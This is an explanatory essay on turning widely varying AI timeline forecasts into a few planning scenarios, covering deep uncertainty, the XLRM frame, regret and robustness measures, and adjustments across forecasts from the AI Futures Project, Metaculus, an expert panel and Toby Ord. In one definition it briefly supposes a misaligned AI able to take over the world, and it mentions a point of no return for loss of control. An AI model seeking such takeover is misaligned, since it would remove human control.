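# Reducing a wide range of AI timeline forecasts to a few planning scenarios

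## Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A timeline forecast gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for artificial intelligence (AI) to reach a stated level of capability or effect. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across many domains. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues produced this review at RAND, a US policy institute, and language models did most of the drafting. The review reports that forecasts vary very widely. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116.

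A government department deciding on schools, power stations or safety rules cannot write a separate plan for every date in the range of AI timeline forecasts, so it uses planning scenarios. A planning scenario is one described future, or a bounded group of futures, against which someone prepares or tests a plan. The same sentence can be a forecast or a scenario. "AI matches people at most work by 2029" is a forecast when its author claims it will happen or gives it a probability, and a planning scenario when the department works out what it would do in that case, however likely the case may be.

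Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with defence planning. Defence planners prepare for attacks they think improbable because the consequences would be severe, and they do so without waiting for agreement on the odds. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in the same way, to build scenarios, and warn against optimising a plan around a single estimate. They also think the forecasts have some predictive value, since trends in computing power and capital investment provide real information about the near future.

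### Why planners keep only a few futures

An ensemble is the full collection of forecasts or model runs from which a planner selects scenarios, and scenario reduction means replacing it with a smaller set. The simplest reason to do this is that users can look closely at only a few scenarios, as Eker and Kwakkel (2018) note in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein, cited by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, suggests that when people play out a course of events in their heads, they usually handle no more than three key variables and six steps from one situation to the next. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios* cites one energy modelling study that found 441 feasible ways for Europe to become carbon neutral and another that generated 1,968 designs for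 a fully renewable European electricity system, and observes that decision-makers find such output hard to interpret.

Using fewer scenarios also reduces computation and staff time. A computer search that tests 1,000 candidate plans in 10,000 futures needs ten million model runs, while the same search with four futures needs 4,000. After the model runs, staff usually still have to work out budgets, legal powers and responsibilities for each scenario. Eker and Kwakkel point out that a short list makes better use of limited resources.

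McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) surveyed studies of water planning in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* and found scenario sets of two very different sizes. Sets had about 3 to 9 scenarios when each one was a coherent description of a possible future, usually developed through discussion among experts and affected parties. When researchers wanted to cover a broad range of combined changes, they generated about 100 to 15,000 scenarios by computer, with little outside input. Each of these scenarios is a combination of values for a model's inputs, such as rainfall, demand and the discount rate. People can remember and discuss four scenarios but not thousands, though using only four leaves most combinations untested.

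Some projects use both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* grouped 40 scenarios from six computer models into four families, each with its own storyline. Lempert and colleagues remark that the report was a United Nations consensus document and that the panel did not set out to produce any deeply unpleasant future. A set of scenarios can therefore leave out cases for reasons unrelated to their plausibility.

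These three are generally the sharpest critics of small scenario sets. They call the choice of a handful of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary", and argue that people are drawn to stories with one dramatic event, so slow, cumulative change tends to be left out. They propose keeping hundreds to millions of futures in a computer and searching them for cases where a plan fails. This only partly removes the arbitrariness, because someone still has to choose the models and ranges that generate the futures. Decision-makers will also still want the results in a form they can discuss.

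### Deep uncertainty

The standard definition of deep uncertainty also comes from Lempert and colleagues. It is a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these things:

- the models that describe how the main forces produce the outcome;
- the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in those models;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

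*Deep uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) distinguishes not knowing from being unable to agree. It sets out five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 2, a planner can attach probabilities to the possible futures, and at level 3 can still rank them by likelihood. Deep uncertainty begins at level 4, where people can list the possible futures but cannot agree on a ranking, and extends to level 5, where they know only that they do not know.

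AI timelines look mostly like level 4. Forecasters can list the candidate dates, and many are willing to rank them, but they rank them differently. Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. But Sarma and colleagues report that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are the same, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

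One source of such disagreement is model structure, the mechanism and equations that a forecasting model uses to turn its inputs into a date. A parameter is a number inside a given structure. Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person one working day, "arrival" means completing tasks that take about one working year, and the length of task doubles at a constant pace. Going from one day to 256 days takes eight doublings, so arrival is four years away if each doubling takes six months and eight years away if each takes twelve. Two forecasters who differ only on the doubling time disagree about a parameter, and a few more measurements may lead them to agree.

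Two more forecasters disagree about the structure of the model. The third accepts the six-month doubling time but thinks that AI speeds up AI research, so each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. Arrival then comes in just under three years. The fourth thinks that present methods will stall at tasks of about a month and that further progress must wait for an invention. In the fourth model, the doubling time hardly affects the arrival date, and no value of it will reproduce that forecaster's answer.

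Lempert and colleagues argue that a model's structure limits the futures it can represent, and that no test can establish the right structure for long-term forecasts because predictions can't be repeatedly compared with outcomes. This is perhaps slightly too strong for AI, since a model of AI progress also makes predictions for the next few months, which forecasters can check. But a constant trend, one about to accelerate and one about to stall can fit the same recent data almost equally well.

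### The XLRM frame and a worked example

Planners who work under deep uncertainty commonly sort a problem into four parts, known by the letters XLRM. Lempert and colleagues used the frame for a study of sustainable development over the twenty-first century:

- **X**, the exogenous uncertainties: factors outside the planner's control, such as the rate of economic growth.
- **L**, the policy levers: the actions open to the planner, in that study chiefly a tax on pollution.
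- **R**, the relationships: the equations that connect actions and outside factors with results.
- **M**, the measures: the standards for judging results, such as improvement in income, length of life and environmental quality.

*The Exploratory Modeling Workbench* (Kwakkel, 2017), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, condenses the frame into M = f(X, L), where the function f stands for the relationships and returns a result M for any combination of outside factors X and actions L. Uncertainty about structure concerns f itself. Kwakkel handles it by adding to X a switch variable with one setting for each rival version of the relationship, or by running several separate models. The computer can then vary the structure in the same way that it varies growth rates. The switch covers only the structures that somebody has thought of and written down.

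The later steps use a fictitious example with invented numbers. An agency has collected nine forecasts of the number of years until AI matches people at most work. They come from three model structures, with three parameter settings each. The forecasts are 2, 3 and 5 years if progress accelerates, 6, 9 and 13 years if it follows a steady trend, and 18, 25 and 40 years if AI needs a new method first.

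The agency must choose one of three plans. Plan A might be a package of emergency measures that work at once and then go out of date. It scores 50 if arrival comes within 10 years and 20 if it comes later. Plan B might be a large new institution that takes eight years to build. It scores 0 if arrival comes before year 8 and 100 from then on. Plan C, a staged programme, scores 0 before year 4, 50 from year 4 until year 10, and 80 from year 10. Any score under 40 counts as failure. In the frame's terms, X is the structure and its parameter setting, L is the three plans, M is the score, and R is the scoring rules and the models that give the dates.

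| Model structure | Years until arrival | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerating | 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accelerating | 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Steady trend | 6 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Steady trend | 9 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Steady trend | 13 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| New method needed | 18 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| New method needed | 25 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| New method needed | 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
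| **Equal-weight average** | | **36.7** | **55.6** | **52.2** |

The example deliberately assumes that the plans have no effect on the arrival date. A real government's AI policy might well bring that date forward or delay it, and Kwakkel includes cases like this, where decisions interact over time with the system they are about, under deep uncertainty.

### Robustness and regret

Plan B has the highest equal-weight average, though it scores zero in four of the nine cases. An agency that could accept those odds might choose it. Under deep uncertainty, many planners instead look for robustness, meaning how well a plan performs across the scenarios considered, by a stated measure. Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures, and they want this to hold across the differing values of the parties involved.

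"Reasonably well compared with the alternatives" needs a number, and regret supplies one. Regret is the gap between a plan's result in a scenario and the best result that any available plan achieves there. Lempert and colleagues, following the statistician L. J. Savage, write it for a plan j in a future f as

regret(j, f) = max over all plans j′ of performance(j′, f) − performance(j, f).

If arrival is in year 3, plan A has the best score, 50, and plan B has a regret of 50. If arrival is in year 25, plan B has the best score, 100, while plan A has a regret of 80 and plan C has a regret of 20. Savage's rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The rule is appealing here because it requires no probabilities, but a single far-fetched scenario can decide the outcome. This is one reason RAND's method does not follow the rule mechanically.

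Kwakkel sorts other measures of robustness into three families: measures that count how often a plan reaches an acceptable level, measures of regret, and descriptive statistics of the results. Eker and Kwakkel use one from the last family, the average divided by the standard deviation. A plan scores well on it if its average is good and its results vary little. The measures give the following results for the nine forecasts.

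| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 36.7 | 55.6 | 52.2 | B |
| Cases without failure | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | C |
| Largest regret | 80 | 50 | 50 | B and C |
| Average ÷ standard deviation | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | A |

Each plan is best by some measure. Plan A is best in the last row because its results are mediocre in every case. It would also win on relative regret, which is regret divided by the best attainable score. In its worst cases plan A gives up 80 per cent of what was attainable, while plans B and C give up all of it if arrival comes in year 2 or 3. The rankings differ because the measures reward different things. The agency has to decide whether it most wants a high average, protection against failure or a result that will not make it look foolish afterwards. It should decide this before removing any forecasts from the list, because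 otherwise it cannot tell which removals matter.

Lempert and colleagues argue that nobody has a sound basis for weighting distant futures by probability, and that parties to a dispute will pick the weights that favour their own policy. This counts against having the agency plan around a weighted average of the forecasts, although they grant that weighting by probability is the only logically consistent way to decide where its assumptions hold. They also allow weights late in an analysis, provided that the analyst then checks how far the weights would have to move to change the conclusion.

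In the example, a fairly small change in the weights would change which plan has the best average. Weighting all the forecasts equally gives each structure one third, but only because the agency happened to collect three forecasts from each. Plan B has the best average until the accelerating structure's weight reaches about 44 per cent, plan C from there to about 55 per cent, and plan A above that. These thresholds assume that forecasts within a structure have equal weight and that the other two structures split the remaining weight evenly. Two officials who put the chance of acceleration at 40 and 60 per cent would therefore choose B and A respectively, even if they agreed on every parameter in every model.

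## Putting AI timeline forecasts on a common footing

The nine forecasts in the agency's example all give a date for the same event, with no conditions attached. Published forecasts, however, give dates for different events, some apply only if nobody slows AI development, and several rest on the same evidence. An agency that pooled them without adjustment would average answers to different questions and count some of the evidence several times.

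### The current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its members date a ladder of milestones:

- An **automated coder** exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** exists when the company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
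- **Top-expert-dominating AI**, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

These forecasts have moved quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead gave that milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's previous median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030, according to a post of his reproduced in *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger thezvi. The blogger's own chance for 2027 is a little under 50 per cent.

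The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The paper uses a demanding standard for AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-range questions.

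Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls in between. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

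| Forecast | Method | Target | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Trend extrapolation, a model and judgement | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The same | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pooled user forecasts | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None; written criteria settle the question |
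| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pooled user forecasts | First general AI system | October 2032 | None; written criteria settle the question |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050; 20% chance of no such agreement before 2100 | The median assumes agreement before 2100 |
| Forethought (Toby Ord), 2026 | Personal judgement | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval 2029 to 2126 | None stated |

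The last column affects which dates can be compared. Until August, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of the authors assumed the opposite. It then decided that all its forecasts would describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The April and August dates are therefore not strictly one series, even though the same people produced them.

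Removing a condition takes a further forecast:

P(arrival by year t) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival by t, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival by t, given a slowdown).

The middle of the range for TED-AI is a 50 per cent chance of arrival before 2028, assuming no slowdown. If an agency sees a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would rule out arrival before 2028, the unconditional figure is 0.7 × 50, or 35 per cent. A company planning around other people's decisions would want the unconditional figure. A government that might impose the slowdown itself should keep the conditional one, because including the chance of a slowdown in the forecast would prevent it from comparing acting with not acting.

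### Separating the events

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasts of "AGI" often conflate. *Capability existence* is when a system with the capability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to have a significant, measurable effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are dating different stages.

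The AI Futures Project's milestones and the Metaculus questions belong to the capability stage. Metaculus has to use checkable criteria, which Sarma and colleagues think narrows the target and probably makes the dates earlier. The expert panel's event is also a capability, but it partly depends on public recognition. Ord's event combines a capability (the power to take over) with an effect on the world (a faster rate of progress). He chose it because most plans need to produce results before that point, so it fits best under transformation.

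Some planners need a date for the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The three stages do not include this point, though thezvi lists it among the things people might mean by a timeline. It could come before deployment or long after it. No forecast in the table gives a date for it, so an agency mainly worried about loss of control has no direct forecast to use.

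The best-known case of mismatched targets is the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues for the research group AI Impacts. The 2116 median for "full automation of labour", already mentioned, comes from this survey. Sarma and colleagues also report its median for "high-level machine intelligence", which was 2047. This 69-year difference within one survey shows how easily a gap between dates can mislead. The survey is too old to represent current opinion, and a planner should replace it with the newest round.

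Respondents put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, a gap better explained by a framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes the answers, than by the time society needs to adopt a technology it already has. Sarma and colleagues offer the framing explanation too, but their summary comes close to the adoption one, describing full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. High-level machine intelligence, in the wording that Forethought quotes, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations are made up of tasks, such machines could also do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

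Adjusting for definitions can't fix an inconsistency like that, which also limits how precisely anyone can interpret a survey. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can move answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, so two survey medians a decade apart may differ only because the questionnaires did. A smaller problem is that one passage of their review describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much easier standard from an older survey. A reader who combined that definition with the 2023 survey's date of 2047 would attach the date to the wrong event.

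### From dates to distributions

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Forethought reproduces a distribution that Kokotajlo gave for the arrival of TED-AI before the November update. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he saw only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A newspaper could accurately report either 2028 or 2030 from this forecast, but neither year would show that he put one tenth of the probability more than 25 years away.

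An agency should record the chance of arrival by several fixed dates, such as 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100. Many forecasters publish only a median and an interval, so getting these probabilities requires fitting a curve to the published points. The choice of curve matters most for the late dates.

Ord's forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of arrival within 3 years, 50 per cent within 12 and 90 per cent within 100. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its 10 and 90 per cent points lie the same multiple away from the median. Ord's median is four times his 10 per cent point, so a lognormal curve through those two points reaches 90 per cent after 12 × 4 = 48 years, not the 100 he gives. The curve fits his early years well, giving 21 per cent within five years where he says about one in five. But it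 leaves only about 5 per cent for arrival after 2100. If the agency stretches the upper half of the curve to pass through his 100-year point, that figure becomes about 14 per cent. The curve has to match every number the forecaster gave, because one that fits well near the median can still remove most of the long tail.

With a conditional median the tail can disappear entirely. The expert panel's 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Write q for the chance of that, 0.8, and F(t) for the probability of arrival by year t in the worlds where it happens. Then

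P(arrival by t) = q × F(t).

By 2050 this comes to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The unconditional median is the year in which F reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. How much later than 2050 that is depends on the rest of the curve. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies the median answers to two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. It is still much better than entering "2050" in a list of medians, which ignores the remaining 20 per cent. That 20 per cent covers worlds in which AGI comes after 2100, never comes, or comes without the experts agreeing that it has. An agency should keep it as a separate case, because a plan for a late arrival may not suit a world in which AGI never arrives.

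The stretched curve puts Ord's chance of transformative AI by 2050 at about 66 per cent, against the panel's 40 per cent for AGI. Ord is thus considerably more confident of transformative AI, the harder event, than the panel is of AGI. Comparing the two medians, 2038 and 2050, would show this less clearly.

### Marking forecasts that share evidence

Lifland and colleagues reached their November forecast by six routes:

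| Route | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
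| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| The group's main model, keeping only runs that match the latest estimate of acceleration | Median February 2027 |

The six methods agree to within about eighteen months, but they overlap, so they are much closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to six. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the main model, and two others draw on staff reports of how much the tools speed up their work. A report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, underlies the whole update, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single source for their change of view.

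METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times. If the 80 per cent is right, METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.24 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.3) and 2.6 times (1 + 0.8 × 2). An error in the central estimate would shift several of the six dates together. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

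A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is r, their average is as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With six forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 1.7. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI forecasts, because none of them has come due. The formula mainly warns against treating the number of methods as a measure of confidence.

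Forecasts can also depend on each other because the same people made them or because the forecasters influenced one another. For its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the automated coder by three methods, based on task length, the speed-up that programmers get and company revenue, and the dates were very similar. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. But one team chose the parameters for all three methods and ran them through one model, and its members admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Kokotajlo had also lengthened one of his estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. His forecast therefore already includes their opinions, and an agency that lists all three men separately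 counts part of the same judgement more than once.

Ord's distribution raises the same problem less obviously. He argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason for a broad distribution, and the views of Kokotajlo and others therefore help to set its width, so his distribution works better as a summary of an ensemble than as another member of it.

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and think that their common movement towards earlier dates strengthens the evidence. The methods seem less independent than that. People who forecast on Metaculus can read the published models, and the review itself notes that markets often move quickly after a major model release. Naam observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many of the charts in circulation also rely on METR's measurements of the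 length of task that AI can complete. He instead uses data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work, and concludes that the well-known forecasts overstate current abilities. Even if his conclusion is wrong, he draws on separate evidence, which adds more to an ensemble than another extrapolation from the evidence already in use.

The agency can add columns for data, authors and model to its list, and group the forecasts that share an entry in any of them. If it uses weights, it gives each group a weight and divides that weight among the group's forecasts. It should keep the near-copies, because the differences between them show how far a forecast moves when only its parameters change.

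### One conversion, worked through

Lifland's new median for the superhuman AI researcher is 2027. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts AGI in 2050, 23 years later.

Part of the gap comes from timing. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and Lifland's median was about 2030 until that report appeared. The gap is 20 years if we use his earlier median.

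Differences in definition explain a little more of the gap between the forecasts. AGI as the panel defines it must be able to do a lawyer's job, which a superhuman AI researcher need not. But Lifland and colleagues expect broader abilities to follow quickly, and an author in the middle of their range gives TED-AI an even chance of arriving by the start of 2028. One year is a fair allowance for that step. It is hard to say whether TED-AI or the panel's AGI is the higher bar. TED-AI has to match top experts, while the panel asks only for better than the 90th percentile, but in every non-physical occupation and with most of its members agreeing that the bar has been met. Allowing two more years for that agreement is a guess, and a generous one if the systems are as capable as the definition requires.

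| Step | Years explained | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Published medians, 2027 and 2050 | – | 23 |
| Evidence that appeared after the panel answered | 3 | 20 |
| From AI research to all cognitive work | 1 | 19 |
| From existence to agreement among experts | 2 | 17 |

Differences in definition account for about three of the 23 years, and about 17 remain. The panel's median leaves out the 20 per cent of cases with no agreement before 2100. Including them would make the median later, so 17 years is probably an underestimate in that respect. But Lifland assumes no deliberate slowdown, and some of the panel may have expected one, which may explain part of the gap. The agency cannot say how much without the panel's own estimate of the chance of a slowdown.

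The one-year allowance also comes from Lifland, the forecaster with the earlier date. Someone who doubts that automated research leads quickly to broad ability would put many years between the same two milestones. The conversion is therefore sound only for moving Lifland's own forecast to a new target. How much such doubts reflect different model structures has to be measured separately.

### Forecasts that must stay apart

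No general rule for converting a capability date into a transformation date is defensible. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which productivity gains across the sector lagged the first use of electricity by two to four decades. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and that capable AI might speed up its own adoption. If an agency added a lag of zero to 40 years to the Metaculus date of 2032, its transformation date would fall between 2032 and 2072. Almost all of that range would come from the agency's choice of lag rather than from the forecasters. The agency may still want to explore such cases, treating the lag as an outside factor (X in the XLRM frame), but it should label them as its own constructions.

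The 2023 survey's two medians also have to be kept separate, since the difference between them measures the effect of wording. Conditional and unconditional forecasts have to be kept separate too, unless someone has supplied the probability of the condition. A forecast of when AI will reach a computing-power threshold can't substitute for a forecast of capability, because the same amount of computing can produce systems of quite different ability. Some regulators find these thresholds attractive because officials can observe them more easily.

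The forecasts in the table therefore form at least three ensembles. The first covers the automation of AI research, assuming no slowdown. The second covers broad cognitive ability, and within it the agency should keep the conditional TED-AI forecast separate from the panel and Metaculus forecasts. The third covers transformation and contains only Ord's forecast, which is a reason to look for more forecasts of transformation rather than borrow dates from the other two ensembles.

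Which ensemble to use depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used. They would tie labour and education policy to economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. A department responsible for both would have to reduce the forecasts twice, and may well end up with different planning scenarios for its security staff and its schools.

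## Measuring how much of the disagreement is about model structure

After the adjustments for timing and definition, Lifland's date and the expert panel's still differ by about 17 years. The agency needs to know how much of this gap comes from model structure and how much from parameters, because new measurements are much more likely to settle a dispute about parameters than one about structure.

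### How each model produces a date

The simplest models extend a trend in the length of task that AI can complete. METR has a suite of about 230 tasks and a figure for how long a person needs to do each one. AI systems attempt each task, usually eight times. METR then fits a curve to each system's results, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in a form equivalent to

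P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons for higher success rates are much shorter. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of just over one hour. A horizon measures an amount of human labour. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that it does not measure how long a system can work independently.

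A forecaster who extends the trend at a constant pace needs three numbers: the present horizon, the doubling time and the horizon that counts as arrival. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The AI Futures Project reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland estimated it at 4.5.

Other forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become by doubling at a constant pace. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took, the horizon becomes infinite after d ÷ (1 − r) months. With d at 4 and r at 0.9, that is 40 months.

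Compute-based models start from the computing power used to train AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better software, and got a median forecast of 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept this kind of threshold but added feedback from AI to research. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so AI reaches the remaining tasks sooner. GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI, works similarly and also models the economy.

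The AI Futures Model keeps the feedback but drops the brain. In its December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project extended METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) an automated coder would require. The model then follows the automation of coding and of research taste. In simplified form, software efficiency S grows at the rate

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^k,

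where R is research effort and k measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that better software improves the AI's research taste, so that R rises in proportion to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − k). If m is larger than k, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, and if it is smaller, progress slows unless computing power or something else makes up the difference. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. In 38 per cent of his simulations the doublings get faster.

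Other forecasters think that present methods lack something that more computing power will not supply. Sarma and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. They also cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032 developers will run out of good public text written by people. Kokotajlo accepts that present methods plausibly have gaps in two areas, learning on the job and learning from little data. But he thinks AI might automate research without closing either gap, and would then soon find the missing methods itself. The strongest version of the opposing view is that present systems cannot invent their own successors. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common errors, including the assumption that AI research is "just hill-climbing", or steady improvement by small steps.

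Slow diffusion is a different kind of mechanism because it adds a lag after the capability exists. Regulators must approve uses, firms must reorganise, and someone must build the robots and factories. Sarma and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms must make a long series of supporting investments before the gains appear in national statistics. A Danish study found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. This is little evidence about the eventual effect, because someone who expects a large but delayed effect would have predicted the same result.

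### Three points of dispute

Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions. The *capability* question is whether existing methods, given more computing power and data, will be enough for AGI. The *diffusion* question is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. The *takeoff* question is how fast AI would improve after matching people at key cognitive tasks. Some experts expect continuous improvement over years, some expect AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks, and some expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to limit the pace.

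| Model structure | What sets the date | Main point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | Doubling time and required task length | Capability |
| Shrinking doubling times | The same, and the rate of shrinkage | Capability |
| AI speeds up AI research | Computing power, automation of research, difficulty of new ideas | Takeoff, and capability |
| New method needed | The wait for an invention | Capability |
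| Slow diffusion | The lag between capability and use | Diffusion |

Lifland and the panel both forecast a capability, so slow diffusion can explain very little of the 17-year gap between their forecasts, except perhaps through panel members who read the question as one about the economy. The remaining explanations in the classification are disagreements about capability and takeoff.

However, the three questions do not match the distinction between structure and parameters neatly. In the AI Futures Model, whether AI research feeds on itself depends on whether m is larger than k, even though it sounds like a question about mechanism. Two people can use the same equations and one can get an explosion while the other gets a slowdown. Classifying a dispute as one about takeoff therefore does not establish whether it is structural.

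Each question also calls for different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would test the capability question by checking whether training runs costing $10 billion or more improve performance on tasks unlike those in the training data. For takeoff, they would track the share of AI research done by AI, although they caution that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. They doubt that incremental observation can resolve the diffusion question, because today's adoption figures may be little help in predicting the adoption of far more capable systems.

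### What structure does to METR's trend

Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and arrival means it can do tasks that take 2,000 hours, about one working year. The horizon must grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings.

| Assumptions | Months until arrival |
|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 4 months | 28 |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 21 |
| Constant 4 months, tasks three times as long | 34 |
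| Each doubling 10% shorter, tasks three times as long | 24 |
| Constant doubling time of 7 months | 49 |
| New method needed | No date |

Replacing the constant doubling time with a shrinking one brings arrival forward by seven months. Requiring tasks three times as long delays it by about six months at the constant rate, and using the longer-run doubling time of seven months delays it by 21 months. The largest difference between any two dates in the table therefore comes more from a parameter, the doubling time, than from the choice between the two structures.

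The result would be different if the required horizon were longer. Kokotajlo is unsure whether an automated coder would need an 80 per cent horizon of one month or one of 100 years. If the requirement is 100 working years, the constant trend takes 54 months to reach it and the shrinking trend takes 30. The shrinking trend would meet any requirement, however large, within 40 months. The result also depends on how fast the doublings shorten. If each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the last, the 2,000-hour task arrives in 24 months, and if each takes 20 per cent less, it arrives in 16. thezvi makes the general point that small changes in acceleration can cause dramatic differences in timing.

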